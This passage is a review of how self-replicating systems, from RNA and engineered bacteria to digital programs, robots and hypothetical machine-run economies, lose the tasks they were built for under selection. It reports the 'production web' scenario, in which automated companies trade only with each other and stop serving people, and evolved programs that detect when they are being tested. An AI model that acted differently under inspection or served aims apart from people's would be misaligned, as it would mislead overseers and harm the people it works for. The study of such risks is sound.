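Mimicry can also benefit the farmer. In the early twentieth century, the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov argued that rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Harvesting and sowing favoured rye plants whose grains were large and stayed on the stalk, like those of the crop, and in cold regions people eventually planted rye on purpose. A weed that resembles a rice seedling can survive weeding without yielding any rice, but a weed with large edible grains is useful as food. Similarly, it is harder for a useless machine to pass the customers' test when the test closely matches what they want.

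### When the customers are machines

So far, the customers have been people. Companies buy things too, and if machines come to run companies, most of the demand for a machine's work might come from other machines.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) states most plainly why demand should keep an economy useful to people. *Ascended Economy?* starts from a world with people and no companies. The first companies have to sell to people. The next can sell to those companies, and so on, so each company exists because of some person at the end of the chain.

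Alexander then describes an exception. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. The pair could keep growing even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. He argues that companies would not finance such a loop because there is no demand for it, so it could arise only by accident. But he admits that one accident might be enough. Nobody wants a desalination unit to fail either, but some will in a large population of copying machines, so what matters is whether the accident spreads.

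Each company in the loop still depends on demand from the other. If the steel is too brittle for robots, the steel company loses its only customer. Both companies keep working for each other, but they provide nothing to anyone outside the loop. The pair is therefore an idler, since it gathers its own materials and puts all its output into its own growth.

Economists disagree about whether an economy can do without human buyers. Anton Korinek thinks it can, and in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) he rejects as a fallacy the idea that people are needed to provide demand. (AIAs are artificially intelligent agents.) His model, set out in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), treats both humans and machines as entities that use part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and something in fixed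 supply, such as land or energy. In one possible steady state of the model, machines produce only for machines.

This result shows that a machine-only economy is internally consistent, but not that it is likely. In Korinek's model, the outcome depends on who controls the resources. In the steady state that is best for people, they receive their wages and all the income from land or energy, while the machines get just enough to maintain themselves. Human demand is then backed by property and lasts as long as people keep that property.

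Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains the best-known account of how people might lose this hold, a story called the "production web". In it, software becomes able to do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they come to trade mainly with one another. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can keep going with no input from outside the group.

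At first the web sells people plenty of cheap goods. People realise too late that its aims differ from theirs. By then they depend on it for basic needs, and its facilities are well defended. Less and less of its output goes to them, and eventually it uses up or destroys the land, water and air they need to survive. Critch also tells versions with the same ending in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves. He therefore attributes the outcome more to competitive pressure to produce than to the decisions of any one company or machine.

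*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, explains a later version of the story in terms of demand. Once automated companies form a closed loop of production and consumption, neither producing nor consuming gives them a reason to protect human well-being. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story and adds an obstacle to regulation. In the retelling, several governments pass laws requiring human oversight of major business decisions, and other countries immediately offer the companies tax incentives to move, because the companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

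However, the story doesn't explain why the web would stop paying people, and it turns into an idler only if that happens. A steel company that deals only with other machines can still pay its profits to human shareholders, who spend them on food and houses, no matter how fast the machines trade.

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, suggests why it might. A company grows mainly out of its retained earnings, which are what is left of its production after wages, payments to the owners of capital, the wear of equipment and taxes. Money paid to households cannot finance growth, so paying people holds back a company's growth as running the desalination unit holds back a machine's reproduction. Pueyo expects companies that pay profits to households to lose out to companies that have no effective owners or belong to other companies. Most of the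 remaining demand would then come from companies buying what they need to grow.

Selection of this kind could be very slow. If one group of companies gives a thousandth of its output to people and a rival group gives nothing, the rival must double in size a thousand times to double its size relative to the first group. Any economy would run out of matter and energy long before that. The share given to people could survive the whole growth period and shrink only afterwards, as companies failed and others replaced them.

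Pueyo argues that a tiny share of an enormous economy might not make people rich. Most of the growth could be in online services, while food remained scarce and companies outbid people for the land and energy needed to produce it, so the share might buy very little. Korinek also sees the danger in the scarcity of things that nobody can make more of, and he lists guaranteed subsistence incomes and property reserved for humans among the possible remedies.

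Pueyo would go further and change what companies are rewarded for, so that demand for a company's products rises with the wages it pays and falls with the natural resources it uses. This proposal resembles the quota that gives places only to copies of machines that delivered water. It keeps competition in place and raises b for the companies that do what people want.

No one has observed a production web. Pueyo's thought experiment assumes almost no political or technical constraints on companies, and Alexander doubts that the future will look like his own scenario. The closest thing to a real loop in Alexander's essay is a case where two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was listed for more than 20 million dollars, but the rising price didn't bring either program any steel, energy or copies of itself.

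## Replicating molecules and engineered microbes that lost their function

No physical machine has yet reproduced by itself for enough generations to lose the function it was built for. Some molecules and bacteria reproduce fast enough that biologists have watched them lose functions unnecessary for reproduction.

### A viral RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are on a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and include the instructions for its protein coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. In a test tube that already contains replicase, the RNA can be copied without these genes, as long as it keeps the stretches that the enzyme recognises.

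Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen to RNA molecules if they only had to "multiply, with the biological proviso that they do so as rapidly as possible". They mixed Qβ RNA with replicase and the building blocks of RNA, waited 20 minutes, and moved a small drop into a fresh mixture, repeating the transfer 74 times. They cut the copying time to 15 minutes from the 14th transfer, 10 from the 30th, 7 from the 39th and 5 from the 53rd. Strands that finished copying sooner left more copies in the next drop.

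After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer start an infection. Each round of copying still lasted 20 minutes at that point, so this loss did not depend on the later, shorter rounds. By the ninth transfer, Mills and colleagues found no full-length strands, and by the 74th the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length. The short strands added new material 2.6 times as fast as the original RNA. Since each copy needed only 17 percent as much material, they produced new copies 15 times as fast. The shorter length alone explains about a sixfold gain, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the short strands also worked better with the replicase.

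Selection removed only the parts of the RNA that copying did not need. Random fragments of Qβ RNA cannot complete a copy. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final strand had lost all three original genes but kept the site that the replicase recognises. The review also describes an experiment with ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three small mutations and copied better in the dye, so selection in this system can also build up an ability that helps copying.

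The comparison with machines is imperfect because, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, the RNA is copied by the replicase and does not copy itself. The lost genes also did not perform an assigned task. They help the virus reproduce in nature, and became useless only because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. A machine that has to build its own copying equipment could not lose that equipment in this way, but its desalination unit is useless for copying from the start.

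### How long a genetic circuit lasts

Engineered bacteria are a closer match, because people add genes to them for a purpose. A cell uses the same protein-making equipment for these genes as for its own, so the extra work often slows its growth.

Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, measured how long genetic circuits, small sets of engineered genes, keep working in bacteria. They gave *Escherichia coli* circuits that make a fluorescent protein, which has no benefit for the bacteria. The circuits sat on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome. Each day the researchers diluted the cultures a thousandfold, leaving room for about ten more generations, and measured how brightly they glowed. They defined a circuit's half-life as the number of generations until its output fell to half its starting level.

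One circuit had a half-life of 7 generations and had stopped working completely by generation 20. All nine parallel populations lost it through the same mutation. The circuit contained two identical stretches of DNA, and a cell copying such repeats can slip from one to the other and leave out everything in between.

This circuit makes its protein only when a particular chemical is present. The populations exposed to the chemical lost the circuit's function in fewer than 30 generations, while those without it still had about half of the function after 300. Both had the same DNA, so the difference is good evidence that the burden of making the protein drove the rapid loss.

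Sleight and colleagues then redesigned the circuit. Removing the repeats while keeping the output high raised the half-life to 17 generations. Another version without repeats, which made about a quarter as much protein as the original, had a half-life of 125 generations. They attribute the difference between the two redesigns to output alone. Multiplying output by half-life gives a rough estimate that the weaker circuit made over four times as much protein during its life as the original, so a lower rate of work may produce more work in total.

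Circuits without the repeats still mutated, but in other ways, including single-letter changes, small deletions and insertions of mobile DNA. Across all the circuits, selection most often favoured damage to the promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on. A broken promoter reduces the load on the cell the most because it stops protein production at the first step.

The researchers also tried to make the bacteria depend on the circuit by placing a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin behind the same promoter as the fluorescent protein and adding kanamycin to the medium. The half-life rose from 71 to 78 generations in one design and from 58 to 66 in another, but neither increase was statistically significant. Mutations on the chromosome had apparently given the cells another way to resist the drug, so they could survive without glowing.

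### Bacteria that stopped making mevalonic acid

Industrial fermentation needs many generations of growth before most of the product appears. To fill a 200-cubic-metre tank, a frozen sample of bacteria must go through about 60 to 80 generations and reach around 10²⁰ cells. Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, imitated this growth in small cultures. Their *E. coli* carried three added genes for making mevalonic acid, a starting material for medicines, flavours and fuels. Production slowed the cells' growth by 30 percent, a slowdown they call the production load. Most of it came from a toxic substance formed while making the acid, so the task harmed the cells as well as using up their resources.

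Five parallel cultures grew for about 80 generations. Production began to fall at generation 34 and was undetectable by about generation 70. Growth sped up over the same period, from a starting rate 28 percent below the final one. An antibiotic in the medium killed any cell that lost the whole plasmid, but not cells that kept the plasmid and whose production genes no longer worked.

Most of the damage came from insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that can copy or move themselves into new places in the genome. At generation 70, over 91 percent of the plasmids had an insertion in at least one of six positions in the first two production genes. The third gene had no insertions. Its enzyme turns the toxic substance into mevalonic acid, so a cell that lost only this enzyme would probably poison itself and be selected against.

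To explain the timing, Rugbjerg and colleagues used what is in effect the model of workers and idlers with a steady supply of new idlers. Its two inputs are the production load and the escape rate, at which producers turn into non-producers. With a load of 30 percent, the ratio of non-producers to producers grows by about 35 percent in each generation of producers.

Suppose one producer in ten million turns into a non-producer each generation. In the model, non-producers then make up less than 3 percent of the cells after 37 generations, when the culture is still at laboratory scale. After 60 generations, enough to fill a two-cubic-metre tank, they make up 96 percent. A laboratory test could therefore easily miss a problem that ruins production in the factory.

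The researchers also checked the model by fitting it to the DNA data without specifying the load. This gave a load of 28 percent, close to the 30 percent they had measured separately. The escape rate was less certain, with estimates from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per generation depending on the data and assumptions.

Lowering the load or the escape rate can make production last longer. Adding salt to the medium lowered the load to about 21 percent and lengthened the half-life of production from 54 to 66 generations. Moving the genes into a strain of *E. coli* without insertion sequences lowered the escape rate. After 89 generations this strain was still producing well, although it made less mevalonic acid to begin with.

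A third remedy relied on *murI*, a gene that the cell needs to grow. The researchers removed it from the chromosome and put it directly behind the production genes, so that many insertions in those genes would also switch off *murI*. This raised the half-life of production from 53 to 63 generations. The most common type of insertion became rarer, but another type became more common, as did small mutations that broke a production gene and left *murI* working.

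### Making growth depend on the product

The *murI* design tied growth to the production genes, but a cell with a broken enzyme could still grow. In a separate experiment, Rugbjerg, Sarup-Lytzen and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic addiction extends the productive life time of engineered Escherichia coli populations*, tied growth to the product itself, mevalonic acid. They put two genes that the cell needs for growth, *folP* and *glmM*, under the control of a sensor protein that responds to mevalonic acid. A cell that stops making the product turns these genes down and grows poorly. In the demand model, this design is meant to make *b* exceed *a* inside each cell.

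The researchers had to tune the strength of the link. If the two genes are too active without the product, non-producers still grow well. If the genes are not active enough with it, producers grow slowly, and selection favours mutations that disable the control. The researchers therefore built several versions and chose one that hardly slowed the producers.

They grew four populations with the link and four without it for 95 generations. At the start, both kinds grew equally fast and made about 3 grams of mevalonic acid per litre. Without the link, production had a half-life of 50 generations and ended below 5 percent of its starting level in all four populations, while the cells' maximum growth rate nearly doubled. With the link, production was still above 95 percent of its starting level at generation 95, and growth had not sped up significantly.

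| Change to the bacteria or medium | Half-life without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra salt in the medium | 54 generations | Half-life of 66 generations |
| *murI* placed behind the production genes | 53 generations | Half-life of 63 generations |
| Strain without insertion sequences | 54 generations | Still producing well at generation 89 |
| Growth genes controlled by the product | 50 generations | Over 95% of production left at generation 95 |

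The experiments used different strains and production genes, so the rows do not form a strict ranking. They do fit the pattern of weeds that survive by looking like rice, in which selection favors whatever passes the test. Kanamycin tested for drug resistance and *murI* for a stretch of working DNA, so cells could pass either test without making the product, which the sensor tested for directly.

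Even this test is imperfect, because the sensor can respond to mevalonic acid in the surrounding liquid, so a non-producer might in principle benefit from what its neighbours make. A mutation could also switch on *folP* and *glmM* permanently. Neither kind of cell took over in the four populations within 95 generations, but that doesn't rule out a takeover in other populations or over a longer time. Three of the four researchers are named as inventors on a patent application for the method.

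In a commentary with the same title, Enrico Bena, Grob and colleagues (2018) add that engineers would need a different sensor for each new product and would have to retune the system. The yeast study *Exploring Selective Pressure Trade-Offs for Synthetic Addiction to Extend Metabolite Productive Lifetimes* notes that researchers have reported only a few successful systems of this kind. The remedy works best when a designer can find a signal that the replicator can't easily produce without doing the task.

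### Vaccines that lose their added gene

Some vaccines under development consist of a harmless virus with an added gene from a dangerous one. The gene makes a protein that trains the immune system, but it does not help the harmless virus multiply and may slow it down. A mutant that loses the gene can therefore outgrow the vaccine.

Bull, Nuismer and Antia (2019), in *Recombinant vector vaccine evolution*, expect this problem to be manageable for a vaccine that stays in the person who receives it. The infection is usually too short for a rare mutant to take over, unless mutants have already built up during manufacture. In their simulations of a mutant with a 20 percent fitness advantage, immunity was 71 percent of normal when the mutant made up about 1 percent of the starting dose, and less than 0.3 percent of normal when it made up half. A clean starting dose would prevent most of this loss,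 but they warn that it would typically not be enough for vaccines that spread from host to host.

Researchers want such self-spreading vaccines for wild animals that are hard to catch, and one has already spread between rabbits and protected them against two diseases. Nuismer, Basinski and Bull (2019), in *Evolution and containment of transmissible recombinant vector vaccines*, worked out how much gene loss a self-spreading vaccine can tolerate. Let u be the daily rate at which the vaccine in an infected animal turns into the plain virus, d the animals' daily death rate and g their daily rate of recovery from the vaccine. R_V is the number of animals that one vaccinated animal would infect in a population without immunity, and R_P is the same number for the disease. If catching the plain virus doesn't make an animal immune to the vaccine, the share of newborn animals that people must vaccinate,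 compared with an ordinary vaccine, is

1 − R_V/R_P + u/(d + g).

The second term is the benefit of spreading, and the third is the penalty for losing the gene. The self-spreading vaccine needs less effort as long as

u/(d + g) < R_V/R_P.

Since 1/(d + g) is the average length of an infection, the left-hand side compares how fast the gene is lost with how long an infection lasts. Suppose that the vaccine spreads half as well as the disease and that an infection lasts 19 days, close to one of the cases that Nuismer and colleagues studied. If the gene were never lost, people would need to vaccinate half as many animals as with an ordinary vaccine. If the gene lasts 190 days on average, they would need to vaccinate 60 percent as many, and if it lasts only 38 days, the vaccine no longer has an advantage.

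The result is less favourable if the plain virus makes animals immune to the vaccine, because the two then compete for the same animals. Any loss eventually drives the vaccine out, although a slow loss may leave enough time to eradicate the disease first. Nuismer and colleagues found that a loss once every 67 days could make even a highly transmissible vaccine worse than an ordinary one. They assumed that the plain virus spreads no faster than the vaccine. If the added gene slows the virus down, the plain virus would spread faster and the result would be worse. As of 2019, nobody had directly measured the loss rate of such a vaccine.

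People can make up for the loss by releasing fresh vaccine. *Designing transmissible viral vaccines for evolutionary robustness and maximum efficiency* concludes that this will be necessary from time to time unless the mutation rate is zero. Some researchers want the gene to disappear eventually, so that an engineered virus doesn't circulate forever. In *Fine-tuning the evolutionary stability of recombinant herpesviral transmissible vaccines*, researchers deliberately limited how long a mouse virus kept an added gene by placing matching stretches of DNA on both sides of it, like the repeats that ruined the fluorescent circuit. The length of these repeats determined how fast the virus lost the gene.

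### What carries over to machines

The model from the fermentation experiments applies to any replicator whose task slows its reproduction. Its two numbers have direct counterparts in machines, but their values could be very different. For example, a machine that spent half of its effort on making water would have a higher load than the bacteria.

A small population of machines could be much safer than a tank of bacteria. At an escape rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, a population of 10²⁰ cells produces about 20 trillion new non-producers per generation. Ellery and Eiben's lunar plan ends with about two million machines. If each copy had the same chance of losing its task, the expected number of losses over the whole plan would be about 0.4, with about a two in three chance of none. Machines would also reproduce much more slowly. The mevalonic acid bacteria went through 50 generations in less than two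 days, whereas Moore's seashore plants, at one generation a year, would need 50 years.

Bacteria also have sources of error that a machine could lack. The strain without insertion sequences kept producing for much longer, and an engineer need not put anything like them on a machine's tape. Cells repair many errors in their DNA, but none of the cells in these experiments could check its added genes against the engineers' original design. A machine could do this, though Sleight and colleagues warn that an error-correcting circuit in bacteria would itself be prone to mutation.

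Finally, a fault in a machine's task may free fewer resources for copying than a fault in a bacterium's. When an insertion stops a cell from making an enzyme, the cell immediately saves the material and energy it would have used. A machine with a cracked filter may keep building the whole desalination unit into every copy and running its pumps, even though it produces no fresh water. It then copies no faster than a working machine, so selection doesn't favour it. The dangerous faults are those that switch the unit off or delete its instructions from the tape, much as the Qβ RNA lost its genes. The threat to the task therefore depends on both how often faults occur and how often they free resources for copying.

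## Software organisms and robots with and without a reward for the task

With self-copying software, experimenters can raise, lower or remove the reward for a task and leave almost everything else the same. This is much harder with bacteria. The programs in these experiments copy themselves into a computer's memory or into the body of an existing simulated robot. They do not build hardware, so the available memory, processor time or robot bodies limit how far they can spread.

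### Tierra: programs with no task

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s to study how diversity evolves. He gave its programs no task except to copy themselves. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, they run on a simulated computer with its own machine language. He wanted to keep the evolving code off real computers, and he needed a language in which a random change would not almost always break the program.

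The programs compete for memory and processor time. The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only in its own block and in a second block where it assembles its copy, but it can read and run code anywhere nearby. When the memory is 80 percent full, a routine that Ray calls the reaper starts deleting programs, roughly oldest first, though programs that make many errors move up the queue. Another routine, the slicer, gives each program a turn on the processor. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage because they have fewer instructions to copy. Copying errors create variation, flipping about one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

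Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions. Its descendants included these:

| Length in instructions | How the program reproduces |
|---|---|
| 80 | Ray's ancestor, which copies itself |
| 45 | A parasite without copying code, which runs a neighbour's |
| 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | A parasite that gets past this resistance |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Captures the processors of parasites and uses them to copy itself |
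| 61 | Can copy itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Sits between such programs and captures their processors |
| 22 | The shortest program that copies itself |

The 45-instruction parasite began with a single flipped bit. The ancestor finds its end by looking for a marker, and the error put a second copy in the middle of the program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45, so it copied only those instructions and left out the copying code. Such an offspring would be sterile in von Neumann's reservoir, but in Tierra it could run the copying code of any intact program within reach. It reproduced faster than its host because it was shorter. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find copying code and died out, and the hosts then recovered. Selection in Tierra therefore does not preserve even a program's ability to copy itself if a neighbour can supply the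 copying code, much as the Qβ RNA lost its replicase gene in a test tube full of replicase.

With equal turns, the programs that still copied themselves also became much faster. The ancestor needed 839 processor steps to make its first copy, while the 22-instruction program needed 146, making it 5.75 times as fast. In other runs, the programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

Tierra's ancestor program had no assigned task, so its descendants could not lose one, but its copying speed gives an estimate of how much a task would have slowed reproduction. The ancestor spends about ten steps on each instruction it copies. If Ray had added a 20-instruction routine that did something useful for him, each copy would have taken about 200 steps longer, or roughly a quarter more time, even if the routine never ran. A program could save this time only by deleting the routine.

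The advantage of short programs depends on how the slicer allots turns. When Ray made the length of a turn proportional to the length of the program, lengths stayed in the eighties for at least 178 million steps, and in one run for 1.44 billion. They then jumped to between about 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. Under this rule, carrying an idle routine would be only a small disadvantage, but running it would still take time away from copying.

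Ray described his programs as "wild" algorithms that did no useful work. He proposed inserting pieces of application software into them and rewarding each program with processor time according to how well its inserted piece performed.

### Avida: processor time for logic operations

Avida, another system of self-copying programs, has a reward of the kind Ray proposed. According to *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, the system hands out enough processor time in each round for an average of 30 instructions per program. A program can get a larger share by reading numbers from its environment and computing with them. Since the total is fixed, any extra time it gets comes from the other programs.

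*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) describes a widely used setting in which programs run faster as a reward for performing any of nine logic operations on one or two numbers. One of these, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree. Each operation is rewarded only once in a program's lifetime, so repeating an easy one brings nothing. The rewards multiply, so a program that can do several operations runs much faster than one that can do only one.

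With these rewards, populations often evolve operations that take many instructions in the right order. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) found that complex operations evolved by building on earlier, simpler ones, provided that selection also favoured the simpler ones. No particular intermediate step was essential. An owner who wants a machine to do a difficult task may therefore also have to reward easier tasks that lead up to it.

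Self-copying programs do not evolve to perform a task without a reward for it. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* compares three Avida worlds of 3,600 programs each, in which 0, 10 or 78 computations earned extra processor time. The programs developed no code beyond what they needed for copying when no computations were rewarded. When 10 were rewarded, different populations acquired different combinations of them.

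The argument about self-reproducing machines concerns a task they can already do, so a closer test is to remove the reward after the ability to do the task has evolved. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* summarises such an experiment. The researchers evolved programs that could do various logic operations, then moved them to an environment that rewarded only EQU. Their descendants lost most of the unrewarded operations. But the lines descended from two of the ancestors always kept one of these, OR, and often became better at it as they became better at EQU.

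Selection for EQU probably also preserved OR because the two operations were linked in the programs' code, as the title's phrase "genetically integrated" suggests. Nobody designed this link, and it protected only one or two operations.

#### How large the reward must be

A reward that exceeds the cost of the task can still be too small, because copying errors keep breaking the code. Suppose that programs with a working routine copy themselves faster than programs without it by a factor of 1 + s, after subtracting the cost of running the routine, and that a fraction u of their copies come out with the routine broken. The working programs hold their place only if

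(1 + s)(1 − u) > 1, which means s > u/(1 − u).

Avida's error rates can make u large. In the experiments of *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, each copied instruction has a one in a hundred chance of error. According to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, the operation AND needs at least nine instructions. If every error in those nine disabled it, u would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 percent, and programs would lose AND unless it let them copy at least 9.5 percent faster. If errors were a thousand times rarer, an advantage of about a hundredth of a percent would be enough to keep AND, provided that the population was large enough for so small a difference to outweigh chance.

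Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, looked for such a threshold by weakening Avida's rewards. When an operation improved fitness by about 7.5 percent or less, no new operations evolved, and populations lost those they already had. At about 20 percent, half of the operations evolved. With Avida's usual rewards, which are much larger, all of them evolved. The result fits the calculation, but it comes from a single study, and the threshold should shift with the error rate and the length of the routine. It also means that Avida's successes with the usual rewards are weak evidence about tasks that bring only a slight advantage.

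### MONEE: robots that pick parents by their work

Avida rewards the task with the same resource that organisms use to copy themselves. A robot experiment called MONEE ("multi-objective and open-ended evolution") separates the task reward from copying. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014) simulated 100 small wheeled robots in an arena about 330 robot lengths wide, with 150 green and 150 red pucks. The robots' assigned task was to collect pucks by driving over them.

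The number of robot bodies never changes. What reproduces is the controller, a small neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds and has 54 adjustable numbers, its genome. Each controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It drives its robot for about 2,000 time steps. The robot counts the pucks it collects.
2. During this time, it sends its genome and its current puck count to every "egg" within about nine robot lengths.
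3. When its time is up, its own robot stops and becomes an egg for 200 steps, receiving genomes from robots that pass by.
4. The egg ranks the genomes it has received by their puck counts and picks one, with better odds for higher ranks. It changes the numbers in this genome slightly at random and starts a new life with the result.

Robots that move around the arena a lot are more likely to get their genomes to an egg, and the task then determines which of those genomes the egg uses. In the control experiment, the egg used a genome chosen at random from those it had received, so pucks had no influence on reproduction.

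Haasdijk and colleagues ran each version 64 times for a million steps, enough for about 450 generations. The robots collected few pucks in either version for the first 100,000 steps or so. Then the number rose steeply in the version that rewarded collecting pucks, and it was still rising at the end. It stayed far lower in the control runs, which had no such reward, because the robots hit pucks only by accident. The reward did not make the robots worse at spreading their genomes, as eggs in both versions ended up receiving about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps.

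This is a weak test of the argument, because a robot that drives around looking for pucks also meets more eggs. The fourth premise, that the task and copying compete for effort, therefore hardly applied.

#### Poisonous pucks

Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, penalized robots for doing the task. Each puck now shortened the remaining life of the robot that picked it up by a fixed percentage, from 0 to 50 percent depending on the experiment. At 50 percent, a robot that collected three pucks at the start of its life would have about 250 of its 2,000 steps left to reach an egg.

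When eggs picked parents at random, the robots evolved to avoid pucks, and the avoidance was stronger when the pucks were more poisonous. This is a simple case of what the argument predicts, because all five premises held and selection worked against the task.

When selection by the eggs favored genomes with higher puck counts, the robots kept collecting pucks even when these were poisonous. Up to a poison level of 20 percent, they eventually collected pucks at the same rate per step of active life as when the pucks were harmless. The rate fell noticeably only at 50 percent, and even then they collected many more pucks than the control robots did with harmless ones. This surprised Haasdijk, because a high puck count doesn't help a genome that never reaches an egg.

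He explained the result by comparing how strongly each kind of selection acted. In the control runs, the correlation between the distance a robot covered and its number of offspring was only about 0.1. In the task runs, the correlation between pucks and offspring was clearly higher than this at poison levels up to 20 percent, but only slightly higher at 50 percent. In the demand model's terms, the earnings from the task (b) stayed above what the same effort would have gained directly (a), but only slightly at the highest poison level.

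#### A market for several tasks

With two or more tasks, a population might concentrate on the easiest and neglect the others. The 2014 experiment therefore counted green and red pucks as separate tasks and gave each an exchange rate. Haasdijk and colleagues define the rate for task t within one egg as

Rₜ = C/Cₜ,

where Cₜ is the number of credits for task t among all the genomes in the egg, and C is the total for all tasks. Each genome's score is the sum of its credits, each multiplied by the rate for its task.

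Suppose an egg has received three genomes with a total of 30 green and 10 red credits. The rate is then 40/30, or about 1.33, for green and 40/10, or 4, for red.

| Genome | Green pucks | Red pucks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 21.3 |
| Third | 0 | 8 | 32.0 |

The third genome ranks highest with only eight pucks because red pucks are scarce in this egg. The green credits are worth 40 in total, and so are the red credits, so the fewer robots do a task, the more each gains from it.

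When a robot could collect both colours without a penalty, the market made no significant difference, and populations collected about equal numbers of each. Haasdijk and colleagues then slowed down robots that mixed colours, to half speed if they collected equal numbers. Most populations without the market ended up collecting almost only one colour, while those with it still collected both in roughly equal amounts. Even when a green puck earned 100 times as many credits as a red one, the robots still spent considerable effort on red.

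The market worked by keeping individual robots versatile, and it failed when the penalty for mixing colours became so severe that each robot had to specialise. It did not produce a stable mixture of green and red specialists, so an owner who needs several kinds of specialised machine could not rely on it.

### When copying itself has to evolve

In Tierra and Avida, the programs run on machinery designed for copying, and in MONEE a fixed procedure moves genomes between robots. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues started without any copier in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026). They filled a grid with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. They divided the grid into 32 regions, each with its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n² + n.

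The experiment gives a program two chances to run:

- **The test.** The program runs alone on three inputs between 0 and 15. It passes only if all three answers are right.
- **The interaction.** The system places the program next to another one in a shared memory of 64 bytes and runs them for up to 512 instructions. It then cuts the memory in half and puts the halves back in the grid. If the code has copied the first program over the second, there are now two of it.

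Passing the test affects only a program's chance of an interaction. A program that fails interacts with a probability of 0.3, while one that passes does so with a probability of up to 1, minus a small penalty for the number of steps it took. In the standard setting, a correct program therefore gets between 2.3 and 3.3 times as many opportunities to copy itself as an incorrect one, but the system never does the copying for it.

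Programs that both copied themselves and solved their task evolved reliably within a million rounds, but the number of solved tasks fell along the way. The first copiers to spread used pairs of instructions that each copied two bytes. This took up all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for solving a task. These copiers still displaced programs that could solve one, because a program that passes every test but cannot copy itself is eventually overwritten by one that can.

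Performance on the task recovered when a second kind of copier took over. These programs used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so they needed only a few bytes for copying and had the rest free for calculating polynomials. They also tolerated mutations better, because most of their bytes did not affect copying, so they took over even in runs without any test. The takeover was slower in those runs, but not for lack of opportunities to copy, since every program got to interact every time.

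Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Another compact copier evolved that had to copy one byte at a time in a loop. It consistently took over when the test was in place, but had not finished doing so after ten million rounds without it. Here, the reward for a task changed how the programs copied themselves, favouring a design that left room for the task.

#### Doing the task only when it counts

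Cicala and colleagues also varied the penalty for slow solutions. A larger penalty did not reduce the rate at which solutions emerged, but it lowered the average number of steps per test, mainly because programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. Selection still favored solving the task, because even at the largest penalty a correct program kept some of its advantage unless it used all 512 steps.

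In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test and the interaction. One of the processor's registers always holds zero during an interaction, but during the test it holds the input, which is zero only one time in sixteen. Some programs halted early only when the register was not zero, and others skipped their copying code in that case. Skipping the copy can save 32 to 46 steps of a test. In the standard setting, this raises the chance of an interaction by at most 0.03, which was still enough for selection to favor it.

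These programs still gave the right answers, so they did not cheat. But their answers count only in the test, and nothing selects for work at any other time. If an owner rewarded desalination units for the water they delivered on inspection days, and the units had a heritable sensor that could detect an inspection, the same process would favour units that ran only on those days.

#### What self-copying costs the task

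In a last comparison, Cicala and colleagues let the system copy programs exactly. A program chosen for an interaction replaced its partner, so all 32 bytes were available for the task. They counted a task as solved once at least 10 percent of the programs in its region gave the right answer for all 16 inputs.

| Type of polynomial | Runs that solved it, programs copy themselves | Runs that solved it, system copies programs |
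|---|---|---|
| Linear | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

The figures come from 2,000 runs of each version. The gap reflects both the extra room and the absence of copying errors, and the figures do not show how much each contributes. Success on harder tasks was lower when the same program had to do its own copying, even though the reward for the task was identical. Because the threshold is 10 percent, a region can count as successful even when most of its programs do not do the task.

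### Who hands out the resource

The four systems differ in what a program needs from the experimenter and in what it can do to get more.

| System | What the experimenter hands out | With a reward | Without a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Turns on the processor | Not tried | Self-copying programs shrink from 80 to as few as 22 instructions |
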